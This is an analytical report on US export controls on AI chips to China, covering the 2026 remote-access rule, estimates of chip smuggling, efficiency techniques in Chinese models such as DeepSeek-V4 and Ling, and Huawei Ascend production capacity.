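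BIS counts the chips in linked data centers together, so operators cannot stay under the threshold just by splitting a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, which would almost certainly include sites that train one model together.

A data center's owner or operator also needs a license if the data center starts providing significant compute to Chinese customers after it has received its chips. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

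The recommender exception covers systems that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. ByteDance, which built TikTok around such a system, can continue to rent large numbers of chips for this purpose, and Alibaba can do the same for its online stores. The exception does not allow either company to train a language model on those chips.

The exclusion for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud provider can bring chips to its data center in Malaysia without a license, but it needs one if it supplies them for Chinese customers who will use more than the threshold. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these companies have to file monthly reports.

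Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." Qualifying shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have until December 21, 2026, to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force.

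Some press reports got these details wrong. The rule applies to customers from countries under arms embargoes, who usually rent data centers elsewhere, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes restrictions on data centers located in those countries. Johnson also writes that companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses, although that period is for data centers with existing Chinese customers. ABC News reported on November 16 that the rule had taken effect immediately, but it took effect three days later.

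The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about whether some earlier rentals were legal. BIS would have to reconcile any broad claim that they were illegal with its own advice from 2009 and 2014.

### Canceled business and doubts about enforcement

The rule affected suppliers within weeks. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers in the region that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

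SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary. The article by Nanos and colleagues also gives a figure of about $11 billion, but that comes from trade statistics they use to argue that smugglers bring chips into China, so the two figures should not be added together.

It is too early to tell how much compute Chinese developers have lost. Existing tenants can seek licenses until February, and some of the canceled orders may resume if BIS approves them. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and run inference abroad. This would make technical sense because a developer can spread inference over many small sites that never exchange data, while a large training run needs its chips in one cluster. But training in China requires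 suitable chips, and Beijing was still keeping most H200s out of the mainland in November.

BIS may find the rule hard to enforce. Its officials have to learn who uses chips in data centers they do not control, and a customer's ultimate parent is not always obvious. They also have to distinguish recommender systems from language models, though both can run on the same hardware. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the agency has the capacity to do this and why it chose these five countries.

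The penalty for existing data centers is also uneven, because future export restrictions would hurt an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips more than one that already has all the chips it needs. The rule is also meant to put pressure on governments, since countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter licensing. Malaysia and Singapore, which want both American chips and Chinese customers, may take that risk more seriously than individual operators do.

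One gap, Nanos and colleagues note, is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The new requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The House bill on remote access might close this gap, but the Senate has not passed it.

### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

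Smuggling, unlike most renting before November 2026, is illegal, and it is much harder to measure. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a central estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

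Nanos and colleagues support their estimate with trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. Part of the gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The gap shows that servers passed through other countries, but not that they contained restricted chips, because ordinary servers are legal to sell to China and fall under the same customs code.

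The servers' price is the stronger evidence. Those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues conclude that many of these servers contained AI chips. That seems likely, although servers with AI chips that are legal to sell in China would also raise the average.

Even if all those servers were illegal, the trade figures would account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. $11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. With eight chips per server, they would hold 220,000 chips and draw about 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on private data about Nvidia's supply chain. SemiAnalysis sells this data, so outsiders cannot easily check it. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source of smuggled chips is re-exports from the United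 States rather than Southeast Asia.

Court cases prove that smuggling happens but give little indication of its total scale. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 5,300 chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro in a much larger case, involving about $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia. These charges are accusations, and prosecutors did not allege that all of the servers reached China.

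In the best-known allegation against a developer, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the kind of smuggling described in the report, which it called "farfetched", but would follow up on any tip. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Blackwell chips, but did not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips.

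The two reports make the claim more plausible than a single rumor would, but both rely on anonymous sources, who may have drawn on the same information. With 3,000 B200s, DeepSeek could repeat V3's pre-training in about 16 days at the same utilization. The Financial Times' account of DeepSeek training in China on chips it had bought before the bans neither confirms nor rules out the claim, because a company with a legal stockpile can also use smuggled chips. Unlike the V3 run, the alleged Blackwell cluster has no public figures to check.

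## Efficiency work after DeepSeek-V3: Ling, sparse attention and DeepSeek-V4

After DeepSeek-V3, Chinese developers kept publishing ways to get more out of their chips. These methods can reduce the arithmetic needed to train a model, the arithmetic needed to run it, or the memory it takes up. Reducing one can leave the others unchanged or increase them.

### Ling: training on whatever chips were available

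Ant Group, the financial technology company behind the payment app Alipay, described its Ling models in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025). The larger one, Ling-Plus, is a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, of which 28.8 billion are active. Ant pre-trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator. It wrote that H100s and H800s were scarce and that commercial AI services needed them at peak hours.

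Ant identified the five accelerators only by letter, starting with the easiest to get. The last column shows Ant's hourly price for each chip divided by the chip's speed.

| Device | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | 8-bit floating point | Price per hour (yuan) | Hourly price per 100 trillion operations per second (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | No | 7.00 | 1.89 |
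| B | 120 | 96 | No | 4.50 | 3.75 |
| C | 312 | 80 | No | 10.00 | 3.21 |
| D | 989 | 80 | Yes | 27.50 | 2.78 |
| E | 147 | 96 | Yes | 5.64 | 3.84 |

C's specifications match those of the A100, D's match the H100 or H800, and E's match the H20. A is probably a Chinese chip, because Ant ran it with a chip vendor's own version of Megatron, Nvidia's training software.

Ant estimated that training on 1 trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million yuan on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%. Over 9 trillion tokens, the difference would be 11.4 million yuan, or about $1.6 million. Most of the saving probably came from device A, the only one that cost less than D per unit of peak computing power. At Ant's prices, the higher amount would pay for 231,000 hours on D, and the lower amount for 726,000 hours on A. Using A would therefore save money but require about three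 times as many chips to finish in the same time.

The saving depends heavily on Ant's assumptions about device D. Ant priced D at 27.50 yuan (about $3.80) per hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2 for an H800. At DeepSeek's price, training on D would have been about a third cheaper than on the alternative. Ant's figures also imply an MFU of only 21% on D. At V3's 35%, the cost of training on D would fall to 3.8 million yuan. The study is good evidence that a company short of H800s can train a large model on other chips at a reasonable cost, but weak evidence that those chips are cheaper.

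The mixture-of-experts (MoE) design saved training compute. In experiments with up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, Ant's MoE models needed about a third as much compute as dense models to reach the same loss. Ant expects the advantage to exceed a factor of 3.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP, but that is more than 3,000 times the compute used in its largest experiment.

Ling-Plus performed about as well as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V2.5. Ant acknowledged that it was worse than V3.

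### Getting the same model from different chips

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and their software may carry out the same step in different ways. Ant first checked that matrix multiplication, other basic operations and communication between chips gave consistent results on each platform. When it then moved training from one platform to another, the loss still followed a different curve.

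The engineers next compared the training software module by module. In the forward pass, they found that the platforms split matrices among chips and calculated the load-balancing penalty differently, and that some communication steps contained errors. Once the forward pass matched, they traced the remaining errors through the backward pass, mainly to the router. Each error was small enough to look harmless when a module was tested alone, but together they changed the result of a long run.

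Ant compared versions of Ling-Plus from devices A and D after post-training. They scored 82.3% and 82.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, and 94.5% and 94.2% on the math test GSM8K. The largest gap was on the AIME math competition, where they scored 33.3% and 26.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

Ant also faced loss spikes, sudden jumps in the prediction error. Short spikes did little damage, but long ones could reduce benchmark scores to the level of random guessing. When Ant's software detects a spike, it skips the update, saves the data and mixes it into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for that step, which makes the update smaller. Retrying makes sense because a spike can come from an unlucky combination of data and model state, or from a faulty chip, and neither is likely to recur in the same form.

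Ant used a method called EDiT for clusters with chips of unequal speed. Each group of chips makes several updates on its own before the groups combine their results. The software can combine them after a set time instead of a set number of updates, so a faster group makes more updates instead of waiting for a slower one. Ant calculated a speedup of up to 66%, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

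### How DeepSeek's sparse attention works

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the work for a whole text grows with the square of its length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces this work by limiting each token to attending to 2,048 earlier tokens. DeepSeek tested it in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025 and described it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

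A small component called the lightning indexer chooses the 2,048 tokens. It gives each earlier token a score:

score = w₁ × ReLU(q₁ · k) + w₂ × ReLU(q₂ · k) + …

Here k is a short list of numbers that describes the earlier token. Each q is a list that describes which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, and the indexer has one q for each of its heads. The indexer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to measure how well they match. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the weights w, which also depend on the current token, determine how much each head counts. The software then runs V3's full attention on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

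*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) expresses the cost as two terms. The indexer's work still grows with the square of the text's length, but the main attention's work grows only in proportion to it. The method pays off because an indexer comparison is so cheap. If V3.2's indexer has the dimensions that DeepSeek gives for V4's, with 64 heads of 128 numbers, then comparing two tokens during generation takes the following numbers of operations:

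Indexer: 64 × 128 × 2 = 16,384

Main attention: 128 × (576 + 512) × 2 = 278,528

For each new token, one layer then needs this much arithmetic, in billions of operations:

| Tokens in the text | Ordinary attention | Indexer | Attention to 2,048 tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.57 | None |
| 16,384 | 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 5 times |
| 131,072 | 36.5 | 2.1 | 0.57 | 13 times |

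On short texts, the indexer adds computation without saving any. Beyond about 35,000 tokens, it takes more arithmetic than the attention to the selected tokens, and the reduction in total arithmetic can never exceed a factor of 17. DeepSeek can run the indexer in 8 bits, so it takes less computing time than the table suggests.

### What sparse attention saves

Sparse attention mainly saves inference compute. It also saves memory bandwidth, because for each new token the chip reads only 2,048 entries of the KV cache, plus the indexer's short lists. It does not save memory capacity, because a later token may select any earlier one, so the software has to keep the whole cache. *XM-Sparse* (2026) compares systems that keep the cache in ordinary server memory and only the frequently used part on the chip.

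Switching to sparse attention also required more pre-training for V3.2. DeepSeek started from the finished V3.1-Terminus model and first trained only the indexer, for 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the existing attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens, which by the 6ND formula took about 6% of the compute used to pre-train V3. Savings during reinforcement learning, where the model generates long outputs, could offset some of this extra compute. DeepSeek's post-training budget was more than 10% of the pre-training cost.

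V3.2-Exp performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on standard benchmarks, and users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, rated the two about equally. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher. That gain may not be due to sparse attention, because V3.2-Exp had also trained on more text.

DeepSeek reports a significant speedup on long texts, based on measurements of its service on H800s. The time saved depends on the chip and its software, and a large cut in arithmetic can bring a much smaller cut in time. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute tuned DeepSeek-V4, which uses a later form of sparse attention, on Huawei chips. Sparse attention took about a quarter of the chips' non-communication time, more than all the large matrix multiplications combined. The arithmetic units were mostly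 idle during sparse attention because the chips were busy finding and moving the selected entries.

Other developers soon adopted the method. Zhipu used it in GLM-5, and the delivery company Meituan published its own version in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026).

### DeepSeek-V4: a shorter list to search

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that can process texts of up to a million tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. By the calculation above, V3.2's indexer would account for about 97% of the attention arithmetic at a million tokens, so DeepSeek shortened the list that the indexer searches.

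Most of V4's layers alternate between two kinds of attention:

- Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into a single entry, using weights learned in training. An indexer then selects 1,024 of these entries in V4-Pro, or 512 in V4-Flash.
- Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries.

For a million-token text, the indexer scores 250,000 entries instead of a million, and the heavily compressed layers have only about 7,800 entries. These layers also attend to the last 128 tokens without compression, because nearby words usually matter most.

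Unlike V3.2's method, this saves memory capacity as well as inference compute. From the dimensions and number formats in the technical report, V4-Pro's compressed cache takes up about 5,000 bytes per token, or 5 GB for a million tokens. V3's cache, at 70,272 bytes per token in 16 bits, would need 70 GB. DeepSeek compares V4 with V3.2 as follows:

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billion) | 37 | 13 | 49 |
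| Arithmetic per new token at 1 million tokens | 100% | 10% | 27% |
| KV cache at 1 million tokens | 100% | 7% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

The scores are for the models before post-training. The savings apply only to very long texts. On a short question, where attention accounts for little of the computation, V4-Pro needs about a third more arithmetic per token than V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

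Compression may reduce accuracy somewhat on long texts. V4's scores on MRCR, a test of finding passages in such texts, were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens, V4-Pro still scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### Training compute, optimizer and number formats

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion. The compute formula gives:

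V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3. V4-Flash took about three quarters as much as V3, yet beat V3.2, which builds on V3, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek credits the architecture, better data and improved training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one method. Sparse attention did save some training compute in V4, because DeepSeek used it for most of the pre-training, which included long texts.

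DeepSeek trained most of the model with the Muon optimizer instead of the common AdamW. An optimizer is the procedure that turns corrections into parameter updates. Muon keeps one running average per parameter instead of two, which saves training memory, and it adjusts each matrix as a whole instead of each parameter separately. A correction often changes a matrix strongly in a few directions and barely in the rest, and Muon evens this out through ten rounds of matrix multiplication. DeepSeek chose Muon because training is more stable and converges faster, which saves compute, but it gives no figure for the gain.

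V4 keeps V3's 8-bit training and adds a 4-bit format, mainly for the experts. Almost all of V4-Pro's parameters are in the experts that the router selects from:

61 layers × 384 experts × 3 × 3,072 × 7,168 ≈ 1.55 trillion

The experts' parameters would fill about 1,550 GB in 8 bits, and they need about half of that in 4 bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 values, so DeepSeek prepared the model for the rounding during post-training. The software rounds each expert's parameters to 4 bits and then converts them back to 8 bits for the calculation, so training requires as much arithmetic as before. When the model generates text, including during reinforcement learning, the chips store and read only half as many bytes for these parameters. The arithmetic is no faster, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one at the same speed as two 8-bit numbers.

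### Communication and stability

V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 experts per layer, and DeepSeek dropped V3's rule that these experts must be on at most four servers. To reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, its software divides the experts into small groups. The chips calculate for one group while they receive the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. This doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, but on Nvidia and Huawei chips it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as software that does not combine these steps.

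DeepSeek calculates that a chip can hide this traffic completely if its links carry 1 GB per second for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 320 GB per second, far more than the 50 GB per second its network adapter delivers. An H20 computes more slowly, so it would need only 48 GB per second, which an ordinary network can deliver.

V4's training was less stable than V3's. DeepSeek traced the loss spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to amplify. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. Two remedies worked better. DeepSeek capped the values inside the experts, and after a spike it temporarily used a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose experts. The second remedy adds about 20% to training time while it is active, but DeepSeek needed it only for short periods. DeepSeek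 says it does not fully understand why either remedy works.

Three months after the V4 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compressed the cache further. The model shares its cache between layers and stores it in 4 bits, which reduces it to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. It also saves compute when reading a prompt by passing most of the tokens through only the lower half of the layers, so it uses 8 billion parameters per token for reading and 16 billion for writing. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. At 16 billion active parameters, this training took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's compute. Before post-training, the model was about as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and programming, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better data.

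### Larger models with a smaller active share

DeepSeek's competitors also made their models sparser. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Zhipu more than doubled total parameters between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 but increased active parameters by only a quarter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives the dimensions of StepFun's smaller model.

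| Model | Year | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Ling-Plus | 2025 | 290 | 28.8 | 9.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 | 32 | 9.0% |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 | 40 | 5.4% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 196 | 11 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 397 | 17 | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
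| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (writing) | 2026 | 552 | 16 | 2.9% |

The share of parameters used for each token has fallen, but the largest models still use a larger number than V3 did. Kimi K3 uses almost three times as many. Its developer used sparsity to build a much larger model rather than to train one of the same size more cheaply.

Sparsity reduces the arithmetic needed for training and inference, but not the memory. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows that, in one configuration, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 could use 5 experts per token instead of 10 with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on 2,000 questions, but it needed as much memory as before. Even in 4 bits, Kimi K3's parameters alone would take up 1,400 GB, enough to fill the memory of fifteen H20s.

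## How many AI chips China can make

Chinese developers have trouble importing H200s and, since November 2026, renting chips abroad, so they depend more on chips made in China. Making an AI chip takes three main steps. A chip factory prints the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A memory maker stacks memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts both on an interposer, usually a thin base of silicon with thousands of fine wires. The scarcest part limits output, and recently that has been HBM.

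### Seven nanometers without extreme ultraviolet

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, prints many of the dies. The best machines for printing circuits use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC's older machines use a longer wavelength and cannot print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern for a layer into several. Each additional exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the others, which raises costs and causes more defects.

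According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process is in the 7-nanometer class and fits 113 million transistors in a square millimeter. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million in the same area on Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The share of working dies, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger. A simple model is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

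Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies of roughly 665 square millimeters each, and its successor, the 950, uses two of roughly 400. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, but at an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would be free of defects. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so it would yield about 10 of the 910C or 32 of the 950. Each 950 is slower than a 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, but the wafer of 950s would still have about twice the total 16-bit speed.

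Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire sees the slower chip as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume. McGuire wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and argues for keeping the export controls. Both explanations may be right, but Huawei should also be able to produce more of a chip that is easier to make.

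SMIC probably has enough capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and smaller processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Even at the assumed 26% yield, 10,000 wafers a month would provide dies for about 1.3 million 910Cs a year. SMIC also uses this capacity to make phone processors, but Huawei is building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

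### Almost three million dies from Taiwan

While SMIC was still increasing production, Huawei also got dies from TSMC, even though US rules forbid TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. An intermediary placed the orders, and news reports identified it as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. The Ascend 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so these dies would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if none were used in 910Bs.

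Huawei relied on this stock in 2024 and 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected it to run out by about mid-2026. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies for the 910B and 910C, but Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for. If McGuire is right, Huawei's 2025 output is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese factories can make on their own.

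### The memory stockpile and its replacement

According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between BIS's announcement of the HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. They estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Some companies later shipped non-functional chips with HBM attached to get around the controls, but SemiAnalysis believes this has stopped.

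In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. This is good evidence that memory was the bottleneck.

The main domestic replacement is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. It already produces ordinary memory in large quantities, but HBM takes additional equipment to make vertical connections through each die and bond the dies into a stack. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. In a newer, similar estimate, Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller Chinese manufacturer, XMC, to supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of the 96 GB version of Huawei's 950DT chip.

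Huawei also found a way to use less HBM. It sells the 950 in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which have the same logic dies, but the 950PR has much slower memory. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because a purported photo of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM.

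Huawei recommends the 950PR for recommender systems and for processing prompts, and the 950DT for training. But the 950PR has about the same ratio of memory bandwidth to computing speed as the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, so slow memory alone does not necessarily rule it out for pre-training.

### Packaging

A single logic die can measure at most about 850 square millimeters, so designers build faster chips by putting several dies in one package. Nvidia uses TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, for this. Huawei is barred from using CoWoS and has not disclosed how its chips are packaged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*.

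Packaging will matter more for Huawei's next chips. The company plans to double arithmetic speed with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them per package. A failed package wastes all the dies and memory in it, so each failure wastes more as packages get larger.

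### Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by Xu (2025), sets out Huawei's plans. The table combines them with Nvidia's specifications. The B300 is a current Blackwell chip, and all speeds are theoretical peaks.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit floating-point speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
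|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | up to about 400 | Not supported | 64 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | Not supported | 128 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 1,000 | 128 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 1,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | 288 | 8,000 |

The 910C has more than five times the H20's 16-bit speed, so on paper it is much better for pre-training. The 950 is the first Ascend chip that can train in 8 bits, as DeepSeek did with V3, but it is only half as fast as the H200. Epoch AI rates the B300 as almost seven times as fast as the 950, based on 4-bit arithmetic. In the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that developers mostly use for training, the B300 is about 4.5 times as fast.

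Actual performance also depends on software, and Huawei's CANN is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although it has about 80% of the H100's peak speed. That finding was about inference, so it does not show how well the chip performs in training.

### Hundreds of chips in one system

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them with fast links. Its Atlas 900 A3, which Huawei's cloud division offers as CloudMatrix 384, connects up to 384 of the company's 910C chips in 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. Huawei's system has a peak speed of 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's. Seven of Huawei's systems would slightly exceed the combined peak speed of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3.

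The fast links are especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, because developers can spread a model's experts over hundreds of chips without sending tokens across the slower network between systems.

The main drawback of the CloudMatrix 384 is its power use. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the NVL72, which is almost four times as much in total and 2.3 times as much per operation. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run the system all year would cost about $390,000, or 5% of its reported price of $8.2 million. China can probably supply the power, since according to McGuire it generates at least as much electricity as the United States.

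However, linking chips does not increase the number available. Each full system uses 384 910Cs, which together contain 768 logic dies and about 3,000 HBM stacks. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all were full, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000 910Cs.

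Huawei seems to have scaled back its plans for larger systems. In 2025, Xu announced one with 8,192 Ascend 950s and another with 15,488 Ascend 960s. But Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reports that the new Atlas 960 raises the maximum from 1,024 chips to 4,096. However, the training version of the Ascend 960 is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

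Huawei also says its interconnect raises MFU on clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If so, a developer would get 75% more useful arithmetic from the same chips. But this is a manufacturer's claim, and DeepSeek reached 35% with V3 on a far smaller cluster.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department gave the lowest, saying in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that Bloomberg's sources described a plan to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies.

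| Source | Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | Not given | 200,000 (all of China) | No estimate |
| Bloomberg, cited by IEEE ComSoc | People familiar with Huawei's plans | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | Supply of dies and HBM | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM |
| McGuire, median scenario | High end of public estimates, then growth | 400,000 | 1 million |
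| McGuire, high scenario | Twice the median | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | Supply of each type of memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire presents 800,000 chips in 2025 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had estimated 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with a 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000, apparently confusing it with the firm's forecast for 2026. The mistake barely affects McGuire's argument, because even in the high scenario Huawei has about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025.

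For 2026, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI seem to disagree by a factor of five, but they mostly count different things. SemiAnalysis assumed that foreign HBM would run out and that no more would be smuggled in. Epoch AI's total has four parts:

- 750,000 950PRs, which use the slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

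The two estimates therefore nearly agree on how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, but they differ on the leftover stock of foreign HBM. By SemiAnalysis's own figures, the Ascends made in 2024 and 2025 needed about 8 million of the 13 million foreign stacks. Other Chinese chipmakers may have used some of the remaining 5 million, but there could easily be enough left for the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate, which need about 3.4 million.

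Epoch AI's estimate is the newest and most detailed, but it may be too high. The figure of 750,000 950PR chips comes from a reported shipping plan rather than a count of finished chips, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT only for the fourth quarter. The total would also require 3 million dies, almost twice the number that Bloomberg's sources mentioned.

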